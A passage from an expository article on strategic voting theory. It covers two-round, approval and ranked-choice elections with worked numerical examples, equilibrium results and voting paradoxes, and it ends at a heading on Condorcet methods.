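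The third equilibrium is fragile because X's supporters value Y almost as highly as X, and would switch to Y once they thought a Y–Z tie about 11% more likely than an X–Z tie. *Stability and Coordination in Duverger's Law* (Fey, 1997) models how a series of polls gives voters information about which tie is more likely and erodes the trailing candidate's support. *A Theory of Strategic Voting in Runoff Elections* (Bouton, 2013) cites Fey's finding that such three-way equilibria are unstable, but notes an exception when the two halves of the majority are exactly equal, as they are in Weber's example. If the groups were 31% and 29%, a slight poll lead for either candidate would draw the whole majority to that candidate.

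Polls may not always have this effect. *Trembling toward Duverger* (2026) studies small electorates in which everybody responds to the same poll at once. With three candidates and only six active voters, the votes can repeat in a cycle of three polls, and in some cycles the winner keeps changing. Plurality voting always settled down in simulations by Durand and colleagues, who let only some voters revise their choice after each poll and had them take earlier polls into account.

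Myatt's objection to the two-candidate prediction is more serious because it concerns what voters know. In the 1970 Senate election in New York, the conservative James Buckley won with 39% against two liberals, Richard Ottinger with 37% and Charles Goodell with 24%. This result fits neither a two-candidate equilibrium, in which Goodell would have received no votes, nor a three-candidate one, in which he would have tied with Ottinger. The standard models assume that everyone knows how much support each candidate can expect. Myatt instead assumed that each voter has a private and unreliable impression of which challenger is stronger.

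That change weakens the bandwagon. Suppose a disliked incumbent has 40% of the vote, so that a challenger needs two-thirds of the remaining 60% to tie. If everyone else votes sincerely, a challenger can tie only if two-thirds of opposition voters truly prefer that challenger. A voter with some information can usually tell which challenger is much more likely to have that support, and switches to that challenger if necessary. If others are already switching based on their own impressions, either challenger can reach two-thirds with a much smaller lead in true support. It is then harder to tell which challenger is more likely to tie, and a voter who switches risks backing the wrong one. In Myatt's model, the only stable outcome is partial desertion, with both challengers keeping some votes. He fitted the model to the 1997 British general election and estimated that the Conservatives may have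 lost nearly 50 seats because of strategic voting.

### What a second round removes and what it leaves

The majority in Weber's example no longer has to agree in advance on X or Y, because the second round has only two candidates. If the majority's votes split 31 to 29 between X and Y, X advances with Z and wins the second round 60 to 40.

Voters still have reasons to vote strategically in the first round, because one ballot can decide who takes second place or whether the leader wins outright with a majority. Take again the voter with utilities of 10, 6 and 0 for A, B and C, and suppose that C is sure to reach the second round while A and B compete for the other place. If A would have a 30% chance of beating C, a second round between them is worth 0.3 × 10 = 3 to this voter. If B would have an 80% chance of beating C, a second round between those two is worth 0.8 × 6 = 4.8. The voter should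 therefore compromise by voting for B, and would stay with A only if A's chance against C were above 48%. This voter has to consider whether A could come second and then beat C, rather than whether A could come first, as under plurality.

In the hundred-voter electorate, B reaches the second round ahead of C by 26 votes to 22 and then beats A. If five of D's supporters, who prefer C to B, vote for C, the totals become A 34, C 27, B 26 and D 13. C takes B's place in the second round and beats A by 66 to 34, so the five get their second choice instead of their third.

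C's supporters have a similar opportunity, since they prefer D to B. If nine of them vote for D, D reaches the second round with 27 votes and wins. But if both groups vote strategically at the same time, C has 18 votes, D has 22, and B reaches the second round after all. In a two-round election, voters therefore have to guess who can qualify for the second round, rather than who can win.

Replacing a sincere winner who would beat every rival head-to-head takes more organisation, because a group must get its own candidate into the second round and keep that winner out. *Why Instant-Runoff Voting Is So Resilient to Coalitional Manipulation* (2025) observes that it is therefore generally not enough for everyone in the group to cast the same ballot. Some may have to vote for a third candidate to fill the other second-round place.

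The push-over strategy depends on a similar choice of opponent. Bouton and Gratton (2015), in *Majority runoff elections*, give an example with a front-runner, R, a strong opponent, S, and a weak one, W. If everyone votes sincerely, R gets 41%, S 30% and W 29%. S then beats R in the second round by 53 to 47, although R would have beaten W. If 11% of each group instead votes strategically, R's strategic supporters vote for whichever opponent they like better, and more of them prefer W. The totals become R 36.5%, W 32.1% and S 31.4%, so R faces W in the second round and wins.

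This works only because the other 89% vote sincerely and keep R in the lead. If all of R's supporters voted strategically, none would vote for R, who would not reach the second round. Bouton and Gratton calculate that if 63% of voters were strategic, a low figure from one study of real elections, over 91% of the electorate would have to rank R first for the strategy to persist in equilibrium. When everyone is strategic, the strategy can persist only if the expected vote shares take exact values, and a small error in the polls would lead many of these voters to vote for R again. They conclude that the strategy may be possible in a small committee but is unlikely in a large election.

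### Two-candidate races in runoff elections

Duverger thought that a second round would encourage more parties, because voters could safely support their favourites first and unite later. Bouton's paper challenges this. His basic model has a majority divided between X and Y and a minority united behind Z. As under plurality, the whole majority votes for X in the first round in one equilibrium and for Y in another.

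A supporter of Y would vote for X in the first round because Z might win a second round. Some first-round voters stay at home for the second round and other people turn out, so a majority in the first round may not be a majority in the second. If X is one vote short of winning outright, a vote for X ends the election and removes that risk. Since nobody else is voting for Y, a vote for Y could put Y into the second round only if almost nobody turned out.

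Both events are extremely unlikely, so the result depends on which is more likely. Let r be Z's share of support and n the expected number of voters, and suppose, as Bouton does, that a completely new set of people votes in the second round. Ignoring less important factors, X and Z tie with probability e to the power −n(√(1−r) − √r)². For the vote for X to matter, this has to happen roughly twice, once in each round, which doubles the exponent. The probability that nobody votes is e⁻ⁿ. The vote for X is more likely to matter than nobody is to vote when 2(√(1−r) − √r)² is less than 1, which means that Z needs more than 6.7% support. Above that level, both two-candidate equilibria exist.

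Voting sincerely may also be an equilibrium. With X on 30%, Y on 26% and Z on 44%, a majority voter's ballot is most likely to matter by deciding whether X or Y faces Z in the second round, so everyone votes for their favourite. With X on 38% and Y on 18%, it is more likely to matter by saving X from losing a second round to Z, so Y's supporters switch to X. In this second example, the two likelihoods are so close that the difference would affect voters' choices only in an electorate of many thousands.

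Bouton found a different danger in two-round systems that let a candidate win outright in the first round with less than half the vote: voters can remain divided in a stable equilibrium even though the candidate most of them oppose is winning. In 2006, Nicaragua required 40%, or 35% with a five-point lead. Daniel Ortega won with 38% while two right-wing candidates split most of the rest, 28.3% to 27.1%. Their supporters could see from the polls that this was likely, but they still had reason to stay divided. A vote for either candidate lowered Ortega's percentage, which helped to force a second round that he would probably lose, and voting for their favourite also helped that candidate qualify for it. Under plurality, they could have stopped Ortega only by voting for the stronger of his two rivals.

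Bouton and Gratton extended the theory to electorates with every possible order of preference, keeping the usual 50% threshold. All three pairs of candidates can then form a two-candidate equilibrium. Sincere voting by everyone cannot be an equilibrium, but one with three candidates sometimes exists. In their example, strategic voting shuts out the candidate whom sincere voting would elect:

| Share of voters | First | Second | Third |
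|---|---|---|---|
| 16% | R | S | W |
| 9% | R | W | S |
| 20% | S | R | W |
| 15% | S | W | R |
| 10% | W | R | S |
| 30% | W | S | R |

S would beat R by 65 to 35 and W by 51 to 49. If everyone voted sincerely, W and S would reach the second round and S would win. In the equilibrium, however, voters expect the outcome to depend on whether R gets a majority in the first round. The 20% who rank S first and R second vote for R to stop W from winning, and a few of W's supporters vote for S. R gets 45%, W 36% and S 19%, and W wins the second round.

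Whether to expect such behaviour in practice depends largely on the risk of an upset in the second round. Bouton acknowledges that if exactly the same people voted in both rounds and kept their preferences, his two-candidate equilibria would disappear at a threshold of 50% or more. A candidate one vote short of a majority would be certain to beat Z in the second round, so Y's supporters would lose nothing by voting for Y. But real electorates do change between rounds, and he shows that a partial change is enough to sustain the equilibria. They would also survive if voters wanted to avoid the cost of a second election. An incumbent could give the majority an obvious candidate to unite behind, even if most of them preferred somebody else.

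The theory explains second-round results less well. In Bouton and Gratton's main model, a front-runner who fails to win outright should lose the second round, because everyone who prefers the front-runner to the runner-up has already voted for the front-runner. Yet in American runoffs, the first-round leader wins about 70% of the time. Bouton and Gratton can account for this by adding sincere voters or by letting the risk of an upset shrink as the electorate grows, but sincere voters also make it impossible for all votes to go to just two candidates. Myatt's point about private information in plurality elections seems to apply to two-round elections too, since voters must agree on which candidate to desert.

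Laboratory evidence gives the theory some support, though voters' reasons for coordinating are not always the ones it assumes. In *Run-off Elections in the Laboratory*, Bouton, Gallego and colleagues (2022) found strong pressure to unite behind fewer candidates under both plurality and two-round voting. This pressure appeared even where sincere voting was an equilibrium under the two-round method, and Bouton and colleagues judged it partly irrational. In real elections, only some supporters of weak candidates seem to desert them. In *Voter Beliefs and Strategic Voting in Two-Round Elections*, Plutowski, Weitz-Shapiro and Winters (2021) found that voters in Brazil's 2018 presidential election left weak candidates for stronger ones at about the same rate as voters in single-round elections elsewhere.

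## Theory of strategic voting with approval ballots

Plurality and two-round elections make some voters choose between supporting their favourite and stopping someone worse. The voter who valued A, B and C at 10, 6 and 0 voted for B instead of A because a plurality ballot allows only one vote. On an approval ballot, the same voter can approve both A and B.

### Why nobody has to desert a favourite

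Approving one more candidate adds one to that candidate's total and leaves the other totals unchanged. Adding an approval for the voter's favourite therefore either helps the favourite or has no effect on the result, whatever the other ballots contain. By the same reasoning, nobody can gain by approving the candidate they like least.

Brams and the mathematician Peter Fishburn made this precise in their 1978 article *Approval Voting*. They called a ballot dominated if some other permitted ballot does at least as well in every situation and better in at least one. A voter's undominated approval ballots are those that approve everyone in the voter's top grade and nobody in the bottom grade. Under plurality, a vote for anyone outside the bottom grade is undominated, so voting for a second choice can be best.

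The result assumes that the approval ballot decides the election. Brams and Fishburn acknowledged that one of their assumptions may fail if another vote follows. Suppose approval ballots choose two finalists for a runoff, as in St. Louis, and a voter prefers X to Y and Y to Z. If Z is sure to reach the runoff, where Y would beat Z but X would not, approving X could keep Y out and elect Z. Merrill and Nagel (1987), in *The effect of approval balloting on strategic voting under alternative decision rules*, found that some features of multistage procedures encourage voters to depart from sincere approval voting.

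Brams and Fishburn's strongest results apply to voters who divide the candidates into two groups, prefer one group to the other, and are indifferent among the candidates within each. These voters can safely approve everyone in the group they prefer. Among methods in which voters mark names without ranking them, only approval voting guarantees these voters exactly one undominated ballot however they divide the candidates.

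If every voter likes some candidates equally, dislikes the rest equally, and approves exactly the ones they like, approval voting elects the Condorcet winner whenever there is one. The voters who approve X but not Y are then the same voters who prefer X to Y, so the candidate who would win head-to-head gets more approvals. Suppose one voter likes only A, 50 like only B, and 50 like both A and C. A is the Condorcet winner and wins under approval voting with 51 votes, against 50 each for B and C. Under plurality, B wins if two of the last 50 voters choose C and the other 48 choose A.

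With three grades, voters have more than one undominated ballot and must again guess which to cast. None of those ballots has a hole, meaning that a voter never has reason to skip one candidate while approving another they like less. With four grades, a voter can have reason to cast a ballot with a hole. Suppose a voter ranks A, B, C, D in that order, while everyone else approves either A and B or C and D. The voter expects one pair to lead the other by at least two votes but does not know which.

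| Ballot | If A and B are ahead | If C and D are ahead |
|---|---|---|
| A | A wins | C and D tie |
| A and B | A and B tie | C and D tie |
| A, B and C | A and B tie | C wins |
| A and C | A wins | C wins |

The best ballot approves the first and third choices and leaves out the second.

In *The Problem of Strategic Behavior under Approval Voting* (1984), the political scientist Richard Niemi called the two-grade assumption contrived and empirically unlikely. Brams and Fishburn concede in a later survey, *Voting Procedures*, that strategy-proofness depends entirely on this assumption. Most voters who can rank three candidates therefore still have to decide whether to approve the middle one.

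### Where to draw the line

Since each approval changes only one candidate's total, a voter can consider the candidates one at a time. If we ignore ties among three or more candidates, approving a candidate is worth the same as a plurality vote for that candidate, namely the sum of the voter's gains over each rival, weighted by the pivot probabilities. A plurality voter must pick the candidate with the highest value, while an approval voter should approve every candidate with a positive value. For the voter with utilities of 10, 6 and 0, approving B is worth −0.004 against A and 0.060 against C, for a total of 0.056. Approving A is worth 0.014 and approving C −0.070, as before, so the voter approves A and B, which together are worth 0.070. A vote against C would also be worth 0.070 because, as Weber's essay *Approval Voting* points out, approving two of three candidates has the same effect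 on the relative totals as voting against the third.

Approving B cancels the voter's help to A if those two tie, so the voter should drop B if an A–B tie is more than one and a half times as likely as a B–C tie. Someone who valued B at only 2 should approve B only if a B–C tie is more than four times as likely as an A–B tie. In the earlier plurality example, the same person needed a ratio of 13 before voting for B.

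If all ties are equally likely, the rule reduces to approving every candidate whose utility is above the average for all candidates. Here the average is 5.33, so B just qualifies. *Analysis of Approval Voting in Poisson Games* (Durand, Macé and Núñez, 2019) gives a formula for three candidates that also includes three-way ties. The possibility of a three-way tie favours approving the second choice if that candidate's utility is more than halfway from the worst candidate's to the best's.

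### The leader rule

Few people could estimate these probabilities. The economist Jean-François Laslier showed that in a large electorate they may not need to. In *Strategic approval voting in a large electorate* (2006), he derived a rule that requires only a guess about who will come first and second:

- Approve everyone you prefer to the expected leader.
- Approve the leader if you prefer them to the expected runner-up.
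- Approve nobody else.

It became known as the leader rule, after the published version, *The Leader Rule* (2009). According to the eigenletter, a newsletter, Rob LeGrand had found the same rule independently in 2002.

Laslier assumed that each approval has a small, independent chance of going unrecorded, so nobody can be certain of the totals. A trailing candidate's most likely tie for first place is then with the leader, and the leader's is with the runner-up. As the electorate grows, these ties become so much more likely than any others involving the same candidate that a voter's best ballot depends only on the order of their preferences, not the strength.

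A voter who prefers A to B and B to C should approve both A and B if polls show B and C in the top two places, in either order. If A is leading, the voter should approve only A. Bullet voting, or approving only one candidate, is the best choice for anyone whose favourite is ahead.

When everyone follows the rule and the resulting totals match what they expected, the winner must be the Condorcet winner. Each voter approves either the leader or the runner-up but not both, so the leader's total is the number of voters who prefer the leader to the runner-up. Since the leader is ahead, that is more than half of the voters, and the runner-up's total is less than half. Every other candidate's total is the number of voters who prefer that candidate to the leader, and it is smaller than the runner-up's. The leader therefore beats every other candidate head-to-head.

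The hundred-voter electorate from the first section reaches this point in two rounds. If a poll shows C first and D second, then under the leader rule 78 voters approve D, 34 approve A, 26 approve B and 22 approve C. D now leads, with A second. In the next round D's total falls to 66, the other totals stay the same, and nobody has a reason to change their ballot.

Laslier's result also rules out ballots with holes, however many levels of preference a voter has. Brams and Fishburn's four-candidate example relied on pairs of candidates who were exactly tied, and Laslier's theorem excludes such ties. If there is no Condorcet winner, however, the rule cannot reach a stable outcome without ties, because whichever candidate the polls show in the lead, a majority prefers someone else and will approve that person.

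### Núñez's counterexample

In Laslier's model, errors affect each approval separately, even when two approvals are on the same ballot. In another common model, the Poisson game, turnout is uncertain instead, and the number of people casting each kind of ballot varies independently around its expected value. If many people approve both B and C, their approval totals rise and fall together, and a tie between them can be very unlikely even when both are doing well.

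Núñez (2010), in *Condorcet Consistency of Approval Voting*, used this model to find an equilibrium in which a candidate whom more than half the voters rank first loses. The invented electorate below has an equilibrium of this kind:

| Share of voters | Ranking | Approve |
|---|---|---|
| 55% | C, B, A | C and B |
| 10% | B, A, C | B |
| 35% | A, B, C | A |

B wins with 65% to C's 55% and A's 35%. C would win if all of C's supporters stopped approving B, but each of them decides alone, and a single ballot matters only when the race is nearly tied. The 55% who approve C also approve B, so B and C can tie only if almost none of the 10% who approve B alone turn out. With n expected voters, the probability of that is roughly e to the power −0.1n, while the probability of a tie between A and B is roughly e to the power −0.046n. With 1,000 expected voters, the tie between A and B is more than 10¹⁸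 times as likely. C's supporters therefore keep approving B to guard against A.

Under Laslier's leader rule, C's supporters would instead see B leading and C second, stop approving B, and elect C by 55 to 45. That result is also an equilibrium in the Poisson game, so the outcome depends on which race voters think is close. The models differ in general, since Durand and colleagues (2019) proved that no stable equilibrium in the three-candidate Poisson game has its ties in the order the leader rule requires.

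### How often approval voters coordinate

Later work by Durand and colleagues suggests that failures like the one Núñez found are rare. In a three-candidate model that allows every ranking and every strength of preference, they proved that if a Condorcet winner exists and each ranking has some support, at least one approval equilibrium elects that candidate. The same is true of plurality, but plurality always has equilibria that elect other candidates too.

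In the example above, nobody's ballot depends on how strong their preferences are. Durand and colleagues searched for equilibria of this type in 10,000 randomly drawn electorates. Among electorates with a Condorcet winner, only 0.1% had such an equilibrium that elected a different candidate. In the remaining typical equilibria, some voters' ballots do depend on how much they like their second choice. The Condorcet winner always wins in these equilibria if utilities for second choices follow the same distribution in every group, symmetric around the midpoint between the utilities of the first and last choices.

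Under the same condition, any winner in a typical approval equilibrium has an average value to voters of more than 0.5, on a scale where each voter's favourite is worth 1 and last choice 0. In a plurality equilibrium, the winner's average value can be little more than 0.25.

Durand and colleagues also simulated a series of polls, after each of which some voters switched to their best ballot. Among electorates with a Condorcet winner, approval voting elected that candidate in 99.96% of cases and plurality in 66.1%. The plurality figure depends heavily on the simulation's design. Voters concentrate on the two candidates who look most competitive in the first poll, which the simulation draws at random, so the Condorcet winner is left out about a third of the time. The researchers justify the random start by arguing that opinions change during a campaign and that early polls may be misleading.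 If early polls tracked real support, the gap between the two systems would presumably be smaller.

The approval result is harder to dismiss because it did not depend on a favourable first poll or on voters approving many candidates. In fact, 68.1% approved only one. Approval voting also stayed clearly ahead when half the electorate ignored the polls and always approved only their favourite.

These simulations have at most three candidates and polls without sampling error, and their strategic voters calculate the chances of ties correctly. When there was no Condorcet winner, the approval polls settled in only 19.3% of cases. Durand and colleagues also cite work by William Gehrlein and Dominique Lepelley, in which a randomly chosen share of voters approves two candidates regardless of the polls. Under that assumption, plurality elects the Condorcet winner more often than approval voting does.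 The advantage of approval voting in this theory therefore comes from voters who adjust their ballots to the competition.

### Two allied camps

That adjustment is hardest to get right when two candidates need each other's supporters to beat a third. Suppose 42 voters back A. Three of them also approve B, and the other 39 see no difference between B and C. Another 30 voters rank B first, C second and A last, and 28 rank C first, B second and A last.

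| What the allies do | A | B | C | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All approve both B and C | 42 | 61 | 58 | B |
| Four of C's supporters drop B | 42 | 57 | 58 | C |
| All approve only their favourite | 42 | 33 | 28 | A |

When everyone cooperates, C's supporters can see that A is far behind and that a few bullet votes would elect C. B's supporters can respond the same way, and if four of them stop approving C, B wins again by 57 to 54. Each camp does best if it withholds approval from the other's candidate while the other camp does not. If too many voters in both camps withhold approval, they elect A, the candidate they all like least.

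The decision rule gives supporters of B and C some reason to stop bullet voting before A wins. A supporter of C who values C at 10, B at 8 and A at 0 should drop B only while a B–C tie is more than four times as likely as an A–B tie. As bullet voting spreads, B and C fall towards A's 42 votes, and a tie with A becomes more likely. For A to win outright, at least 20 of C's 28 supporters and 17 of B's 30 would have to bullet vote.

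The leader rule has an equilibrium here. If voters expect B to lead and A to come second, B's supporters approve only B, while C's supporters approve both B and C. B then wins with 58 to A's 42 and C's 28, which is the order voters expected. The smaller camp helps elect the larger camp's candidate while still approving its own favourite.

Voters may not reach that outcome through repeated polls. If everybody applies the leader rule to a poll of 61, 58 and 42, the supporters of B and C see a race between those two and bullet vote, which puts A ahead. When the next poll shows A leading, they approve both B and C, who tie on 58. They then bullet vote again, and A retakes the lead. Laslier notes that Brams and Fishburn had already found an example in which repeated polling leads to such cycles even though there is a Condorcet winner. The simulations by Durand and colleagues nearly always avoided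 these cycles, but their simulated voters adjusted more gradually.

Niemi objected more broadly that having several sincere ballots to choose from "almost begs voters to behave strategically". Merrill and Nagel found that most strategic approval voting consists of approving fewer candidates, often only one, and that belonging to a coalition increases the incentive to do so. If enough voters approve only one candidate, approval voting gives much the same result as plurality.

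Brams (1988), in *Elect the Lowest Common Denominator?*, replied that approval voting at least lets the supporters of two moderates stop an extremist by approving both. In this example, ten of C's supporters could stop A by also approving B, whereas under plurality 13 would have to abandon C. The numbers are similar, but approving B does not reduce C's total, so the ballots of supporters who misjudge the race still count for C.

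How well the camps cooperate may depend on why they disagree. *One Person Many Votes* (2008) studies a majority divided between two candidates. If its members want the same thing but have different information about who is better, approval voting has a single equilibrium, which produces the result they would have reached by pooling their information. This still holds when some of them have opposite preferences, as long as there are not too many of them. In the example above, all 58 allies have opposite preferences between B and C, so they cannot count on that result.

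The 1970 Senate race in New York, which Buckley won against two liberals, Ottinger and Goodell, had a similar structure. Brams and Fishburn's 1978 article cites an estimate that approval voting would have elected Goodell, who came last, with about 59% approval against 55% each for Buckley and Ottinger. A modest amount of bullet voting by Ottinger's supporters could have erased that lead.

### What counts as a sincere approval ballot

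The four supporters of C who drop B have cast sincere ballots by the usual definition, because they have not approved anyone they like less than B. They have also voted strategically, because they used the polls to decide how many candidates to approve. Lehtinen observes in *Behavioral Heterogeneity Under Approval and Plurality Voting* that ballots with holes are extremely rare, and that the claim that approval voting makes strategic voting unnecessary is based on this rarity. That claim does not address Niemi's complaint, which was about the choice among ballots without holes.

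Some researchers have looked for a stricter definition of sincere approval voting. Merrill and Nagel distinguished five forms of sincere and insincere voting under this method. Durand and colleagues modelled non-strategic voters in two ways. In the first, voters act as if nobody else were voting and so approve only their favourite. In the second, voters may cast any ballot that doesn't skip a candidate while approving one they like less, and with three candidates they behave exactly like strategic voters. Laslier concluded in *In Silico Voting Experiments* (2010) that sincerity does not specify how people will vote under approval voting, and he simulated approval voters only as responding to expected results.

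Brams and Fishburn accept that the winner can depend on where voters set the cut-off between candidates they approve and those they don't. They consider this an advantage because it makes approval voting more responsive to voters' preferences than methods that give voters less freedom. Critics such as the mathematician Donald Saari consider the method too sensitive to that choice. Niemi added that even where approval voting can be relied on to elect Condorcet winners, voters sometimes have to approve candidates they disapprove of. The disagreement also affects measurement, because simulations that count a strategic change in the cut-off as manipulation give approval voting high manipulability scores.

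## Theory of strategic voting with ranked-choice ballots

An approval voter who marks both a favourite and a compromise may help the compromise beat the favourite. A ranked ballot avoids this by counting for one candidate at a time. In the example of the two allied camps, B's 30 supporters can rank C second, and C's 28 can rank B second, without hurting their own candidate. The count eliminates C first and moves those 28 ballots to B, who beats A by 58 to 42. If C's supporters left B off their ballots, A would win.

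### What a ranked ballot protects

Under ranked-choice voting, adding a further choice to a ballot can neither harm nor help any candidate already on it. Woodall (1996), in *Monotonicity and Single-Seat Election Rules*, calls these two guarantees later-no-harm and later-no-help. They hold because a lower choice has no effect until the count has eliminated everyone ranked above it. *Strategic Voting Axioms for Multiwinner Elections* (2026) proves that under the single transferable vote, the multi-seat version of ranked-choice voting, reordering the lower choices never affects the candidates above them.

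Neither bullet voting nor burying a strong rival can therefore help a favourite, and bullet voting can give voters a worse result. If D's 18 supporters in the hundred-voter electorate marked only D, their ballots would be exhausted after the first elimination. C would stay on 22 votes, behind B on 26, and be eliminated next. B would then beat A, so D's supporters would get their third choice instead of their second.

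Ranked-choice ballots most benefit voters whose favourite has no chance of winning. Under plurality, the voter who valued A, B and C at 10, 6 and 0 had to abandon A for B once the race was between B and C. Eggers and Nowacki, in *How much of an incentive to vote strategically is there in instant runoff voting?*, explain that ranking A first may do no harm under ranked-choice voting. If A is sure to be eliminated first, the ballot transfers to B in time to count against C.

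Bouton found that the risk of a different turnout in the second round gives voters in two-round elections a reason to desert their favourite. Ranked-choice voting also removes this reason, because the same ballots decide every round.

### Centre squeeze

These guarantees work against D, the Condorcet winner, whom the count eliminates first in the hundred-voter electorate. A's 34 supporters prefer D to C, but the count never uses that preference because A reaches the final round. Woodall (1994), in *Properties of Preferential Election Rules*, describes the method as keeping votes near the tops of the ballots where it can, whereas a Condorcet method gives lower preferences equal weight from the start. He also quotes Dummett, who had helped start the search for strategy-proof methods, as calling the protection of earlier choices "quite unreasonable".

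A's supporters can avoid the problem by compromising, since D wins if five of them rank D first. They lose nothing by doing so, because A would have lost to C in the final round anyway.

The same thing can happen to a centrist on a left–right scale. Suppose 100 voters are spread evenly from 0 to 100, with candidates at 30, 50 and 70. The candidate at 50 would beat either rival head-to-head, but is nearest to only the 20 voters between 40 and 60, and so is eliminated first. If the rivals were at 10 and 90 instead, the centrist would get 40 first choices and win. *Are Condorcet and minimax voting systems the best?* (2018) also illustrates this squeeze, with one rival just to the left of the centrist and another just to the right.

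Tomlinson, Ugander and Kleinberg, in *The Moderating Effect of Instant Runoff Voting*, proved that ranked-choice voting has a moderating effect compared with plurality when voters and candidates lie on a line. If voters are spread evenly, an extremist can win only if no moderate, meaning a candidate in the middle two-thirds of the line, runs. When only one moderate remains, that candidate is nearest to more than a third of the voters and so cannot come last among three or more. The moderate then wins the final because more than half the voters are closer to the moderate than to the extremist. Plurality does not guarantee this result, because moderates can split their vote.

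Centre squeeze also affects campaigning. Ogren (2023), in *Candidate Incentive Distributions*, compares two voters whom candidate B might win over. One could move B from second to first, above A. The other will keep C first but could move B from third to second, also above A. Under ranked-choice voting, the first voter is worth more to B, because the second helps only if C is eliminated. Under a Condorcet method, both changes add one vote to B's head-to-head total against A.

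Green-Armytage, in *Four Condorcet-Hare Hybrid Methods for Single-Winner Elections*, writes that compromising works under ranked-choice voting only in relatively rare situations, such as when the method misses the Condorcet winner or when majorities form a cycle. Those are not the only situations, however, since voters can also create a squeeze:

| Voters | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
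| 25 | Z | X | Y |
| 20 | Z | Y | X |
| 28 | X | Y | Z |
| 27 | Y | X | Z |

X is the Condorcet winner. When everyone votes sincerely, Y is eliminated and X beats Z by 55 to 45. If five of the 20 voters in the second row rank Y first instead, the first-choice totals become Z 40, Y 32 and X 28. X is then eliminated and Y beats Z by 60 to 40, so those five voters get their second choice instead of their third.

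### When one ballot decides the result

A voter deciding whether to compromise has to consider ties at each stage of the count. With three candidates, a ballot can break a tie in the final or a tie for the last spot in the final. If the tie is in the final, ranking the candidates in true order of preference is always best. The table covers ties for the last spot, for a voter who prefers A to B and B to C, and assumes that the final would not be close.

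| First-round leader | Tied for the other place | When to rank someone else first |
|---|---|---|
| C | A and B | B, if B would beat C but A would not |
| B | A and C | Never |
| A | B and C | If A can beat only one of them, that one; if A can beat neither, B |

The first row is the usual case for compromising. The last row includes the push-over strategy, in which a voter who prefers A ranks C first so that A faces C instead of B. A sincere ballot would not break the tie between B and C, because it counts for A.

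In *The Probability of Casting a Pivotal Vote in an Instant Runoff Voting Election*, Baltz (2025) calls a ballot indirectly pivotal when ranking one candidate causes another to win, as when a vote for C elects A in this way. His example uses invented numbers for an Alaskan race. Mary Peltola has 120,000 first choices, Sarah Palin has 60,000, and Nick Begich and Chris Bye have 30,000 each. Bye loses every tie and Palin wins every tie. As the ballots stand, Bye is eliminated first, and his votes bring Begich into a tie with Palin. Begich is then eliminated, and his votes bring Palin into a tie with Peltola, which Palin wins.

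Now one more person votes, ranking Bye, Begich and Palin in that order and leaving Peltola off. With that ballot, Begich is eliminated first instead of Bye. Transfers from Begich give Bye 60,001 votes, one more than Palin, who is eliminated next. Palin's supporters ranked Peltola second, so the extra ballot results in a win for Peltola, the only candidate it didn't rank.

Bouton, and Eggers and Nowacki, had calculated the chances of such events for three or four candidates. Baltz derived a formula for any number of candidates, which adds up the possibilities over every order of elimination, of which there are 24 with four candidates. In an earlier version of the paper (2022), he suggested that the growing number of indirect effects might be a reason to limit how many candidates voters can rank. But a lower limit also makes it more likely that all of a voter's ranked candidates are eliminated,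 which weakens the protection for people who support minor candidates.

### How extra support can defeat a winner

Plurality and approval voting never punish a candidate for gaining support. Ranked-choice voting can, which is what its critics mean when they call it non-monotonic. Take this electorate:

| Voters | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 39 | A | B | C |
| 35 | B | C | A |
| 26 | C | A | B |

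Suppose 100 voters give A 39 first choices, B 35 and C 26. C is eliminated, C's ballots go to A, and A beats B by 65 to 35. Now suppose ten of B's supporters move A from last place to first. A rises to 49, but B falls to 25, one behind C, and is eliminated first. B's remaining ballots go to C, who beats A by 51 to 49. The ten extra first choices made A lose, and the ten voters who switched got their second choice elected instead of their third.

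*The Australian Vote* (2025) explains that extra votes hurt the winner only if they come from the rival in the final, who then falls behind a third candidate the winner cannot beat. This requires a three-way contest in which a small swing can change which two candidates reach the final. Ten new voters who ranked A first would not hurt A, because B would still have 35 first choices to C's 26.

B's supporters would need remarkably good information to use this tactic. If nine of them tried it, B and C would tie for last place. If eleven did, A and C would tie in the final, and with twelve A would win outright. In a larger electorate with the same percentages, the tactic would need between 9% and 11% of all voters. They also have a much safer option:

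| What some of B's supporters do | How many it takes to elect C |
|---|---|
| Rank C first | 5 or more |
| Stay at home | 10 to 21 |
| Rank A first | Exactly 10 |

Ranking C first is ordinary compromising, and it works even if all 35 do it. In this example, no voter who wants C to win has a reason to help A.

In a true push-over, voters help elect their own favourite by ranking another candidate first. Green-Armytage gives an example with 23 voters, of whom seven rank A, B, C, ten rank B, C, A and six rank C, A, B. Sincere ballots eliminate C and elect A by 13 to 10. If two of B's supporters put C first, A has the fewest first choices and is eliminated, and B beats C by 15 to 8. If only one did so, A and C would tie for last place. If three did, A and B would tie for last, and if four did, B would be eliminated and C would win. In a two-round election the two voters could return to B for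 the final, but under ranked-choice voting their ballots stay with C. The strategy therefore loses B votes in the final count that it would not lose in the two-round elections studied by Bouton and Gratton, who already doubted that large electorates would use it.

### Staying at home and combining districts

The middle row of the last table shows a participation paradox, or no-show paradox, in which people get a better result by not voting. When ten of B's supporters vote sincerely, B reaches the final round and loses to A. If they stay at home, B again has only 25 first choices and is eliminated, and C beats A by 51 to 39. Plurality and approval voting avoid this paradox when voters cast sincere ballots. With three candidates, a two-round election has the same paradox if the same people vote in both rounds, because it then picks the same winner as ranked-choice voting.

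A candidate can also win in each of two districts and lose when officials count their ballots together. Woodall's 1994 article gives an example by David Hill:

| | A first, B second | B first, C second | C first, B second | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| District 1 | 6 | 4 | 3 | B |
| District 2 | 3 | 4 | 6 | B |
| Combined | 9 | 8 | 9 | C |

B wins each district with transfers from whichever rival comes last there. In the combined count, B comes last and is eliminated before receiving any transfers. Winning every district but losing the combined count is an example of the reinforcement paradox. The mathematician Peyton Young showed that, among reasonable methods using rankings, only those that award a fixed number of points for each position avoid it. Approval voting also avoids it, because each candidate's overall total is the sum of their district totals.

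McCune and Wilson (2025), in *Instant Runoff Voting and the Reinforcement Paradox*, found a striking case in a 2022 Alaska state senate election, where only 132 first choices separated three candidates. For each loser, the ballots could have been split into two groups so that the loser won both. Such splits may be highly artificial, and knowing about the paradox does not help voters decide how to vote. The paradox does make counting harder, because officials cannot find the winner by adding up first choices or winners from each precinct. They need to combine the ballots themselves or a full count of every ranking.

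### What Condorcet methods cure and what they expose

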